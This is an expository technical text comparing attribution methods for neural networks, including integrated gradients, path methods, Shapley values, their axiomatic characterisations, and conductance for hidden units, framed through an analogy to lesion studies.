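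| Method | Photographs, ResNet18 | Photographs, VGG16 | Flowers, ResNet18 | Flowers, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.177 | 0.318 |
| Guided | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.189 | 0.259 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.019 | 0.219 |
| Blur | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.263 | 0.312 |
| Enhanced | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.187 | 0.322 |
| Manifold | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.174 | 0.308 |
| Spectral | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.253 | 0.322 |

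The spectral path had the best score in seven of the nine tested combinations of network and image collection, and it took about 16% longer than the straight path. The rankings of the other methods are unreliable across image collections. For example, IG² beats the straight path on general photographs but falls far behind it on flowers.

The baseline explains much of the spectral path's advantage. In a smaller test with ResNet18, the straight path scored 0.156 and the spectral path 0.345 when both started from a black image. Starting from a blurred copy closed nearly all of that gap, with scores of 0.304 and 0.314. In a pilot study on text, the spectral path came close to the straight path only with a large overlap, which makes the two paths nearly identical. Kim and colleagues state that the mathematical argument for their ordering does not show that the credits are faithful to the network.

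Because the path does not depend on the network, credits still add across outcomes. But the method does not preserve symmetry between pixels. Suppose a network multiplies two pixels, both black in the baseline and both equal to 1 in the image. One is part of a bright two-by-two block and the other stands alone. The single pixel rises later because its pattern has strength 1 and the block's has strength 2. With ω = 0.4, the single pixel gets 97% of the credit, although the network treats the two pixels alike. Kim and colleagues prove the weaker property that if rotating or reflecting the image does not change the output, the map of credits rotates or reflects with the image.

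A pixel that is black in both the baseline and the image can even get credit, because a broad pattern may brighten it partway along the path. In a lesion study, this would be equivalent to crediting a component that the investigator never lesioned.

### One straight path against many edge paths

The enhanced and manifold methods try to avoid states that never occur in the system's normal use. In the comparison above, they did no better than the straight path overall, but this may be due as much to the quality of the image generators as to the idea itself. Ward and colleagues studied the same concern in a much simpler setting, where they controlled which states the model had been exposed to.

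They simulated two features and two classes separated by a curved boundary. The 600 training points came in equal numbers from two clouds centred on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the features were strongly correlated. After training a classifier made of randomised decision trees, they picked 20 points of the second class along the diagonal. They attributed each point's score relative to each of the 600 training points, then averaged the credits. For the straight path, they used Generalized Integrated Gradients, which can handle the jumps in the trees' output.

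At first, both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit. Ward and colleagues then added points spread evenly over the plane, retrained the classifier, and attributed the same 20 points relative to the same 600. With 25 extra points, the binary Shapley value began to favour feature 1, while the straight path's credits changed less. With 100 extra points, the ratio of the Shapley credits exceeded 2 for some test points. With 200, it reached 6, while the straight path's credits stayed relatively stable.

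This result arises because edge paths between the two clouds pass near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the original data had almost no points and the classifier's predictions were unreliable. The straight path stays near the data. Ward and colleagues conclude that edge paths suit problems in which features actually switch from one value to another, and they recommend the straight path when no other path has a clear meaning.

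The experiment supports the claim about sensitivity, but it does not show that the straight path's credits are more accurate. The true boundary is asymmetric away from the diagonal, and the classifier learned that asymmetry from the extra points. The Shapley value changed because it depends on the function's values at the corners, and those had changed. Ward and colleagues say that the equal credits at the start reflected only how decision trees fill in regions without data. They also chose the boundary to highlight the difference between the methods, and all three researchers helped develop Generalized Integrated Gradients.

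By contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, regard the calculation along edge paths as correct and the straight path as a shortcut that may give individual features the wrong credit. Their method restores a random set of features completely, follows a straight path from there to the full input, and averages the credits over many such sets.

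With two components, the random set is empty half the time and contains one component the other half. For t1·t2², the credits average to 5/12 and 7/12, midway between the Aumann–Shapley and the binary values. For the backup pair, they add up to 1/2 instead of 1, because the output is already at its full value on a path that starts with one component intact. Completeness holds on every path from the fully lesioned state, but it is not guaranteed for an average over paths with different starting points. Liu and colleagues say they are interested in the relative sizes of the credits.

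### From pixels to components

All of these experiments attribute a network's output to its inputs, without lesioning any internal component. The formulas apply unchanged to lesions of internal components, because they require only a response function and participation levels. The examples in which a method gives an essential component no credit or treats two interchangeable ones differently also apply.

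The rankings do not carry over to internal components, because these have no human annotations to match and the spectral order relies on the structure of photographs. In tissue, a guided path would require measuring the effect of every remaining component at every step, and measurement noise could determine which one recovers next. In an artificial network, the derivatives take little compute. The later section on partial ablation in trained networks covers paths inside language models.

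The preference for the straight path also needs a separate argument when the attribution is to components rather than inputs. With correlated inputs, the straight path passes through familiar states more often than the edge paths do. With components, it passes through states in which everything works at half strength, and these may be less familiar than states in which one component is missing. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random units, so they have been trained with units missing but not with every unit weakened. A small stroke leaves a patient's brain near a corner of the cube, whereas a disease that weakens all regions together keeps it near the straight path.

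Ward and colleagues suggest choosing a path from evidence by taking the most probable chain of transitions between the two end states. For lesions, the chain could come from repeated scans of patients as a disease progresses. If the scans showed that t2 was always about the square of t1, the credits in the running example would be 1/5 and 4/5. If half of the patients followed that course, and t1 was the square of t2 in the other half, the average credits over all patients would be 0.35 and 0.65.

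A path of observed states also removes the dependence on the dose scale. Suppose the patients' surviving fractions of cells satisfy t1 = t2 at every stage. The team that measures component 2 by its surviving connections, u = t2², still writes the outcome as t1·u, but its path is now the curve u = t1². It credits component 1 with 1/3 and component 2 with 2/3, as does the team that counts cells.

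## Which axioms single out the straight path

Few investigators have repeated scans that would let them trace a path. Most papers instead start from axioms, which are properties that a fair attribution should have, and work out which paths are compatible with them. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or from a network's odd responses to altered inputs. The argument then depends entirely on the axioms, so it matters what each one assumes and whether it still makes sense for lesions.

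### Friedman's theorem

The central result comes from cost sharing. Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) considers smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when somebody demands more, and methods whose shares are never negative. It proves that such a method is an average of path methods, on paths that never move backwards, if and only if its shares add up to the total cost, are additive across cost functions, and are zero for a participant who never affects the cost (the dummy axiom).

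The argument is simplest when each component consists of a few equal pieces, so that the possible states form a grid. If two response functions give component i the same marginal effect at every state, they differ only by a function in which i is irrelevant, so i must get the same credit under both. Its credit is therefore a weighted sum of its marginal effects at each state, with the same weights for every response function. The weights cannot be negative, because each one is the credit i would get under some response function that never decreases.

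The components' credits must add up to the outcome of the intact system minus that of the fully lesioned one, so the outcomes at all the states in between must cancel out. This happens only if the total weight on the steps into each of these states equals the total weight on the steps out of it. The weights therefore form a flow from the fully lesioned corner to the intact one, and any such flow can be divided into streams that each follow a single route. As the pieces shrink, the routes become paths through the interior of the cube. *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods* (Moulin and Vohra, 2003) uses a network flow to describe the methods for whole-number demands, without the dummy axiom.

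When two components can each only be restored whole, there are two routes, so a method is determined by the weight it puts on restoring component 1 first. Symmetry sets this weight to one half, which gives the binary Shapley value. With partial lesions there are infinitely many routes, and many different averages of them satisfy symmetry. The theorem explains why the binary Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley value have so much in common, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

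### The claim of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues used Friedman's theorem to argue for integrated gradients. They stated that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, which requires the same credits for two networks that compute the same function. They then argued that the straight path is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs get equal credit if the function treats them alike and they have the same value and the same baseline. They acknowledged that an average over several paths, such as the binary Shapley value, can also satisfy all these axioms.

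For any curved path, the symmetry argument constructs a function on which that path violates symmetry. Suppose component 1 is at a higher level than component 2 along a stretch of the path that starts with both at level a and ends with both at level b. Let the function be t1·t2, but held constant at a² where the product would be lower and at b² where it would be higher. This function treats the components alike and changes only during that stretch. There, the marginal effect of component 1 is t2, which is smaller than t1, the marginal effect of component 2. Component 1 therefore gets less credit, which violates symmetry.

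Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, prove a rigorous version of this argument and show that it falls short of the claim. Symmetry constrains two inputs only if they share both a baseline and a final value, so the path may curve for any other pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example in which an input that has to travel a distance d has covered the fraction s^(d²) of it at stage s. From a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 1), this path is straight, and for the function x1·x2², x1 gets 1/3 of the credit and x2 gets 2/3. From the same baseline to (1, 1/2), x2 covers a larger fraction of its distance than x1 does at every stage between the endpoints, and the shares become 2/3 and 1/3. They also tried a stronger symmetry axiom that covers inputs with different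 values, and found that it still admits other paths.

Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines without a justification. They also corrected the proof of completeness, which had assumed only that the output is continuous and has derivatives almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase meets that condition, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative would give no credit for its rise from 0 to 1. Their corrected proof assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change and derivatives at almost every point of the path itself.

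For lesions, stating the symmetry axiom in terms of participation levels closes the gap in the symmetry argument. Every component's level runs from 0 to 1, so all pairs of components share a start and an end, and symmetry forces their levels to be equal at every stage. But this works only if equal levels represent equal lesions, which is hard to justify for different kinds of components.

### Paths that turn back

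Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a more basic problem with applying Friedman's result to neural networks. Friedman's cost functions never decrease as an input increases, and his cost shares are never negative. A network's output can decrease when an input increases, so its credits must be allowed to be negative. Without Friedman's restrictions, paths that move backwards also satisfy the 2017 axioms.

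In one of their examples, the function is x1·x2, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 0). The path raises x2 to 1, raises x1 to 1, and then lowers x2 back to 0. x1 gets a credit of 1 and x2 gets −1, although x2 has the same value at both ends. Another example uses the running function, x1·x2². The path goes once around the edges of the square, back to the start, and then along the diagonal. x1 gets −2/3 and x2 gets 5/3. In a lesion study, this would be like restoring component 1 and then component 2, letting them fail again in the same order, restoring both together, and counting the credit from every step. Component 1 would get negative credit although restoring it never makes the outcome worse.

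Adding laps around the square to a path can shift the credits without limit. For x1·x2, each lap in one direction moves one unit of credit from component 2 to component 1, so adding n laps to the straight path gives credits of 1/2 + n and 1/2 − n. These still sum to 1, so completeness holds. Lundstrom and colleagues leave open whether any method satisfies the 2017 axioms without being an average of path methods.

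Adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity repairs the claim. The axiom says that no component may get negative credit if the outcome never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, meaning a path on which no component moves backwards. A method satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of path methods that use monotone paths.

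The proof extends Friedman's theorem to functions that can decrease. If a response function F has bounded slopes, adding a large enough multiple of the sum of the levels, c·(t1 + ... + tn), gives a function that never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to this function and to the added term, with the same weights on the same paths. By linearity, subtracting the credits of the added term leaves the credits of F as an average over those paths. Lundstrom and colleagues extend the result to networks with kinks, provided the paths do not run along the kinks.

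The same gap affected a result of Sundararajan and Najmi, who had reduced attribution for arbitrary models to two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues construct a method for a single input that returns F(baseline) − F(input), which is the correct credit with its sign reversed. This method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, the two axioms that the reduction required, but it is not the difference of two valid cost shares. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom excludes the method and makes the result hold.

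For lesions, non-decreasing positivity is a mild requirement, because negative credit would be hard to interpret if restoring a component does no harm in any state. But the axiom does not determine which of the remaining paths to use. The eight axioms that Schut and colleagues verified for their method do not determine this either, since the method includes both the binary Shapley value and the Aumann–Shapley value as special cases.

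The intermediate versions of that method have a defect that those eight axioms don't rule out. Including irrelevant brain regions in a study can change the credits of the relevant ones. For t1·t2², raising components in groups of two gives component 1 a credit of 1/3. If two components that do nothing are added, components 1 and 2 fall into the same group in only a third of the orders, and otherwise one rises before the other. Component 1's credit becomes 1/3 · 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 4/9.

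Friedman excludes such behaviour by requiring consistency, which means roughly that settling one participant's share and dividing the rest by the same method changes nobody's share. With a mild axiom about irrelevant participants, he shows that the Aumann–Shapley method is the only additive and consistent extension of its own two-participant version. Groups of two match the straight path when there are two components but differ from it when there are four, so they must violate one of his conditions. The binary Shapley value is also consistent, so consistency does not settle the choice between it and the Aumann–Shapley method.

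### Four characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four results that single out the straight path. Each requires at least one property that the binary Shapley value lacks.

| Deciding requirement | Other axioms | The binary Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A single path that never moves backwards | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Averages n! paths |
| Proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity | Gives 170 and 46 to tissue patches of sizes 5 and 1 |
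| Symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy | Gives component 1 of t1·t2² a credit of 1/2 instead of 1/3 |
| Credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents | Continuity under polynomial approximation | Splits every such product equally |

The main reason to require a single path is that it takes far less computation than n! paths. Affine scale invariance requires the credits to stay the same under a linear change of units. Such a change can carry any baseline to 0 and any input to 1, so the path must have the same shape for every baseline and input. This excludes the path above that was straight for (1, 1) and curved for (1, 1/2).

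Proportionality requires each component's credit to be proportional to its amount when the outcome depends only on the sum of the amounts and the baseline is zero. The idea comes from investment, where each investor should get a payout in proportion to what they put in if the return depends only on the total invested.

The economist Peyton Young introduced symmetric monotonicity to cost sharing in 1985. It requires that if component i's marginal effect under one function is nowhere larger than component j's under another, then i's credit per unit of change is no larger than j's. When the two effects are equal everywhere, the credits per unit must be equal.

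In the running example, t1·t2², the marginal effect of component 1 is t2². Component 2 has the same marginal effect in t2³/3, which depends on component 2 alone, so component 2 gets all of the credit there, 1/3. By symmetric monotonicity, component 1 of t1·t2² must also get 1/3, and by completeness component 2 gets the remaining 2/3. In t1²·t2, component 1's marginal effect is 2·t1·t2. This is also component 2's marginal effect in t1·t2², so component 1 of t1²·t2 gets 2/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend this argument to all products of powers and then approximate other smooth functions by polynomials.

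The disputed assumption lies in the step from one function to the other. In t2³/3, component 2 goes from 0 to 1 whatever happens elsewhere. In t1·t2², the effect of restoring component 1 depends on how far component 2 has recovered at that moment. Equating the two cases assumes that the components recover together, as they do on the straight path. An investigator who expects whole components to fail can reject the axiom, because component 2 would then always be at level 0 or 1 while component 1 is restored.

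The characterisation by exponents is even closer to assuming its conclusion. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a product in which x1 has exponent 100 and x2 has exponent 1, with both inputs 2 above their baselines, so the total is 2^101. They consider an equal split naive given the function's structure, and find it more equitable to give x1 100/101 of the total. The continuity condition then extends this rule from products to every function that polynomials approximate well. But for lesions, the exponent depends on how we measure the dose. The component with exponent 2 when we count cells has exponent 1 when we count connections.

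### Applying the axioms to lesions

When components have no natural dose scale, affine scale invariance is too weak to fix the credits. It does not settle whether to count a component's cells or its connections, for example, because the two scales are not related linearly. One could instead require Sprumont's ordinality, under which no increasing change of any component's scale affects the credits. This excludes the straight path and every other path through the interior of the cube, because a suitable change of scale can move a state where two components are partly lesioned anywhere else in the interior. Only paths along the edges, which restore whole components one at a time, are unaffected. No single edge path treats the components alike, so symmetry then requires an average over several.

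Proportionality suits components of the same kind, such as two patches of identical tissue or two copies of one enzyme. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that the principle does not always hold when investors contribute different kinds of things, and that it looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. Unlike components raise the further difficulty of deciding which amounts to add. Suppose the outcome is the square of a total supply, to which component 1 contributes t1 and component 2 contributes t2²:

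F = (t1 + t2²)²

If the investigator measures both components by what they supply, the amounts are equal and proportionality gives each 2 of the total of 4. If the investigator uses t1 and t2 instead, proportionality does not apply because the outcome is not a function of t1 + t2, and the straight path gives 5/3 and 7/3. Supply is a reasonable common unit here, but an enzyme and a membrane may not supply the same kind of quantity.

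Adapting implementation invariance to internal components takes more than a change of scale. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the axiom because training can reach different parameter settings that compute the same function, and the credits for a network's inputs should not depend on which one it reaches. A study of internal components is about those differences in implementation. Consider three systems whose output equals their input. The first passes the input through one unit, the second splits it equally between two units, and the third has two units that each carry all of it and outputs the larger value. Removing one unit eliminates the first system's output, halves the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. The units should therefore get different credits in each system, although all three systems compute the same function.

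A version of implementation invariance for lesions would require equal credits for two systems with the same response function F, that is, the same outcome at every combination of participation levels. Any method that takes only F as its input satisfies this automatically. Janzing and colleagues remark that the original axiom is pointless if it concerns functions and not algorithms. The lesion version does exclude methods like IG², whose search uses activity that F does not include.

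Even this weaker version depends on how one lesions the components. Doubling a unit's output and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. F is also unchanged if a lesion scales the output toward zero, but F and the credits can change if a lesion adds noise of a fixed size, because the doubled unit loses less of its signal.

### When a stronger component gets less credit

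The best-known case against the straight path uses the function F = min(x1, x2). With a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3), x1 is the smaller of the two along the whole straight path, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The binary Shapley value gives each input 1/2, since F stays at zero when only one input is switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this example themselves and call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

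The difficulty becomes sharper when one input changes. The table keeps x2 at 2 and increases x1.

| x1 | Outcome | Straight path: credits of x1 and x2 | Binary Shapley: credits of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9, 0 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising x1 from 1 to 3 doubles the outcome, yet its credit on the straight path falls from 1 to 0. This violates Sundararajan and Najmi's axiom of demand monotonicity, which requires that if a function never falls when a given input rises, raising that input while holding the others fixed should not lower its credit. In cost sharing, a customer who could lower their own bill by demanding more would have a reason to waste. The binary Shapley value satisfies the axiom because raising such an input never lowers the marginal contributions that make up its credit.

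Part of the problem is the kink in the function. As x1 goes from 1.99 to 2.01, the credit drops from 1.99 to 0. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients cannot produce such jumps if the network's derivatives change at a limited rate, but can in networks with kinks.

The violation remains after the function is smoothed to remove the jump, as in the chain of three enzymes with resistances of 1, 2 and 7. On the straight path, enzyme 2 gets 20% of the normal flux of 0.100, a credit of 0.020. Doubling the amount of enzyme 2 halves the resistance of its step to 1. The flux rises to 0.111, but enzyme 2's share falls to 1/9 and its credit to 0.012. Its Shapley credit rises from 0.033 to 0.037. Adding more of an enzyme reduces its straight-path credit whenever its step has less than half of the total resistance.

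The lower figure makes sense if the credit measures control, because the pathway depends less on the exact amount of enzyme 2 when there is more of it. Likewise, x1 stops being the limiting input once it exceeds 2. However, removing enzyme 2 entirely now causes a loss of 0.111, up from 0.100, so a credit that measures what the system would lose without it should rise. Demand monotonicity is a reasonable requirement for a credit that measures this loss, but not for one that measures control.

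The serial path, where all inputs grow at the same absolute rate until they reach their final values, avoids the problem without averaging over edge paths. For the inputs (1, 2), both grow to (1, 1), and then x2 grows alone. For (3, 2), both grow to (2, 2), and then x1 grows alone. By symmetry, each input gets half of the outcome, so the credit of x1 rises from 1/2 to 1, as it does under the Shapley value. Raising the final value of x1 extends the early part of the serial path without changing its direction, whereas it tilts the whole straight path. In a separate paper, Friedman shows that paths with a suitable property of this kind generate all the demand-monotonic methods. However, the serial path lacks affine scale invariance, because its shape depends on the units of each input.

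Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients with the binary value, which they call Baseline Shapley and for which they also give a uniqueness result. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) distinguishes the two methods by one axiom each. Both satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Baseline Shapley adds demand monotonicity, and integrated gradients adds proportionality.

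Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality together leave only the straight path. The straight path violates demand monotonicity, so no method can have all six properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn favour integrated gradients where their axioms fit, but they doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

The choice therefore depends on the comparison the investigator wants to make. Proportionality keeps credits compatible between two laboratories that divide the same tissue into different numbers of patches. But the straight path can give an enzyme less credit in a plant that makes twice the normal amount of it than in a plant that makes the normal amount. A reader who takes credit to mean importance would then wrongly conclude that the plant with more of the enzyme would lose less without it.

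## Hidden units: conductance and turning a unit down directly

Integrated gradients began as a way to credit a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. A lesion study of the same network requires credits for its hidden units, the neurons and filters between the input and the output. Researchers have extended the method to hidden units in two ways: some turn the input down and work out how much of its effect passes through each unit, while others turn the units themselves down. The two methods can give different credits even in a network with only two units.

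### Integrated gradients on the inputs

Written out for a network f, an input x and a baseline x′, the formula described earlier gives input value i the credit

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + s·(x − x′)) ds

Multiplying the gradient at x alone by xᵢ − x′ᵢ takes less computation, but it fails where the output saturates. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so this measure gives x no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. On the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct credit of 1.

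Methods such as DeepLIFT get past the flat region in one large step by comparing each layer's values on the input with its values on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios of large differences, so these methods can give different credits for two networks that compute the same function.

The network must also give a neutral answer on the baseline. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, compared several baselines for a language model that judges whether a passage is relevant to a query. On 1,000 original texts, the gap between the model's probabilities for "relevant" and "not relevant" averaged 1. Replacing every word with a filler symbol cut the gap to 0.21, and replacing every word with a vector of zeros cut it to 0.67. Replacing only the words of the query left the gap at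 1, so that baseline would leave almost no difference in output to divide among the units.

### Conductance

Let y₁, y₂, ... be the activities of the units in one hidden layer, and suppose the input affects the output only through them. The chain rule then splits the gradient into one term for each unit:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over all units j of ∂f/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ

Putting this into the formula for integrated gradients splits the credit of input i in the same way. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call each part the conductance of unit j for input i:

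Cond(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂yⱼ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ ds

The total conductance of unit j is the sum of Cond(i, j) over all inputs.

These numbers can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit in a layer. Each row sums to that input's integrated gradient, and each column sums to that unit's total conductance. The whole table therefore sums to f(x) − f(x′), so conductance satisfies completeness at every layer.

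The conductances of a layer's units are guaranteed to sum to the full difference in output only if no signal bypasses the layer. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry part of the signal around a layer, so the conductances inside such a layer generally do not sum to the full difference. Adding conductances from different layers is a mistake, because each layer's conductances account for the same difference.

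The table's individual entries show which parts of the input a unit responds to. In a network that rates the sentiment of reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters with high conductance for the words "not good" in the sentence "this is not good". They searched about 4,000 other sentences for high conductance in those filters and mostly found negation and other diminishing phrases, with some errors. Lundstrom and colleagues later developed an efficient way to find the units responsible for a chosen region of an image's credit map without computing the whole table.

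### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute because their software needed several extra gradient operations. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that most of this work is unnecessary when only the totals matter.

Their proof takes a few lines. On the straight path, input i has the value x′ᵢ + s·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which it changes with s. Moving the sum over inputs inside the integral gives

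Cond(j) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂yⱼ · [ Σ over all inputs i of ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/ds ] ds

By the chain rule, the bracket is dyⱼ/ds, the rate at which the unit's own activity changes as the input moves. Therefore

Cond(j) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂yⱼ · dyⱼ/ds ds

This is the path-method formula with the hidden units as components. Their path is the series of activities they take on as the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its final value. The formula no longer contains the inputs, so a program only has to record the units' activities at each step, multiply each change by the gradient at that step, and add up the products. One backward pass per step gives the gradients for every unit in the layer. Shrikumar and colleagues call the method neuron integrated gradients.

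### The input's dial and the unit's own dial

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, h1 = x and h2 = x², whose output is F = h1·h2. At x = 1, both hidden units and the output equal 1.

We find the conductances by raising x from 0 to 1. At stage s, h1 has activity s and h2 has activity s². The gradient of F with respect to h1 is h2, and h1 changes at the rate 1, so its conductance is the integral of s², which is 1/3. The gradient with respect to h2 is h1, and h2 changes at the rate 2s, so its conductance is the integral of s·2s, which is 2/3.

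We can lesion the units instead by keeping x at 1 and multiplying the two activities by participation levels t1 and t2. The output is then t1·t2. Turning both levels up together from 0 to 1 gives each unit an Aumann–Shapley credit of 1/2. Removing either unit alone reduces the output from 1 to 0.

The response function is t1·t2 under both procedures, and only the path differs. When the input is at half strength, h1 is also at half strength, but h2 is at a quarter. Conductance therefore follows the curve t1 = s, t2 = s² across the square, and h2 gets more credit because it lags.

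The same network can be built with a second unit u = x that the next layer squares, so that F = h1·u². The output is still x³, and the conductances are still 1/3 and 2/3. But scaling the two units now gives the running example, t1·t2², and their Aumann–Shapley credits change from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3. In general, recoding a unit's activity by any smooth one-to-one function does not affect its conductance, as long as the next layer undoes the recoding, because the gradient with respect to the unit and the unit's rate of change shift by factors that cancel. Conductance thus avoids the dose-scale problem that arose between counting cells and counting connections, because it varies all the units together by scaling the input.

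Conductance measures the effects of changing the input, which can be very different from the effects of a lesion. Suppose h1 = x, h2 is always 1, and F = h1·h2. The input never changes h2, so h2 gets no conductance and h1 gets all of it. Yet setting h2 to zero would reduce the output to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it a merit that units the input cannot change get zero. That is reasonable if the aim is to trace the input's effect, but a lesion study that relied on conductance would miss an essential component. If the lesion instead replaces h2's activity with its value on the baseline input, which is also 1, the output does not change, and both methods give h2 zero.

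A unit can get credit even when its activity is zero at both ends of the path. Let h1 = x, h2 = 4x·(1 − x) and F = h1·(1 + h2), again at x = 1. Along the path, the activity of h2 rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then returns to 0. The conductances are 5/3 for h1 and −2/3 for h2. Scaling h2 up or down at x = 1 has no effect, because its activity there is zero. This example also violates non-decreasing positivity on the hidden layer, since h2 gets negative credit although more activity in either unit never lowers the output. The axiom fails because the activity of h2 decreases along part of the path.

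Turning down the input and turning down the units directly give the same credits if every unit's activity changes in proportion to how far the input has moved from its baseline, because the hidden path is then straight. This happens in a network built only from weighted sums and ReLUs, with no constant terms, when the baseline is zero. Multiplying the input by s then multiplies every activity by s, and the gradients stay constant along the path. The credits also agree if the output is a weighted sum of the layer's units, because the units don't interact and every path gives the same result.

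### Should the hidden path depend on the layers below?

The 2019 conference version of *How Important Is a Neuron?* argues that the path used to credit hidden units should depend on how the lower layers turn inputs into hidden activity. Dhamdhere and colleagues require partition consistency, which means that if one group of hidden units depends only on one group of inputs, and the remaining units depend only on the remaining inputs, each group of units must get the same total credit as its inputs. They prove that when integrated gradients assigns credit to the inputs, no single path that ignores the lower layers satisfies this requirement.

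A special case in their proof has hidden units y1 = x1² and y2 = x2 and output (√y1)·y2, which equals x1·x2. From a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2, so partition consistency requires y1 to get 1/2 too. Conductance gives y1 this credit, but a straight path in the hidden layer gives it 1/3. (The paper prints 2/3, which is the share of y2, but that also conflicts with the required 1/2.)

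Partition consistency is less compelling for lesions. Halving x1 lowers the output to 0.5, while halving y1 and leaving x1 alone lowers it to 0.71. These are different interventions, so an investigator who performs the second has no reason to want the credits of the first. Dhamdhere and colleagues also do not claim that conductance is the only acceptable method. They prove that their axioms lead to path methods, a result related to the uniqueness theorems in the previous section, and say that proving uniqueness would require a further axiom.

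### Turning units down directly

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that store particular facts in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The outcome P is the probability of the right answer to a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron with normal activity w, they scale that activity from 0 to w and integrate the gradient:

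score = w · ∫ from 0 to 1 of P′(s·w) ds

In this formula everything else stays intact, so for any smooth response curve the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the loss from removing the neuron completely. Lesioning one component by degrees while the others stay at full strength shows the shape of the curve but cannot change that component's credit. Partial lesions can change the credits only if several components are at partial strength at the same time.

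The score in the formula would therefore miss backups, as any single lesion does. Computing it separately for each of BERT's 36,864 neurons of this type, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would also take about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds, so their program probably scales many neurons at once. In that case, its scores are closer to Aumann–Shapley credits than to single-neuron losses.

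*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* selects the neurons that score high on most of the prompts for a fact, about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for their high activity changed it by less than 2% either way. The zeroing result is partly built into the method, since the score is designed to find neurons whose removal lowers this probability. Doubling is a better test because it raises participation to 2, a level the score did not cover.

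*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns a whole set of units up together, along a straight path from zero to their observed values. The units are features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, extracts from a language model's activity. Integrating along this path is the Aumann–Shapley calculation with features as components. The study then adds up the absolute values of the credits over the words of a text, so the totals no longer sum to the change in outcome. It started with 16 points on the path and doubled them up to 128 where necessary, but 13 of 92 runs still did not meet its two conditions.

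### Internal influence and gradient times activation

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed internal influence, which is the gradient of the output with respect to a hidden unit, averaged over a set of inputs that the investigator chooses. If those inputs lie on the straight path from a baseline, the formula matches conductance without the factor for how fast the unit's activity changes along the path.

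Dhamdhere and colleagues show that internal influence can have the opposite sign from conductance because it omits the derivative of the hidden unit with respect to the input. For example, if the only hidden unit is y = −x and the output equals y, the output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so the unit's conductance is −1. Its internal influence is +1, because increasing y would raise the output.

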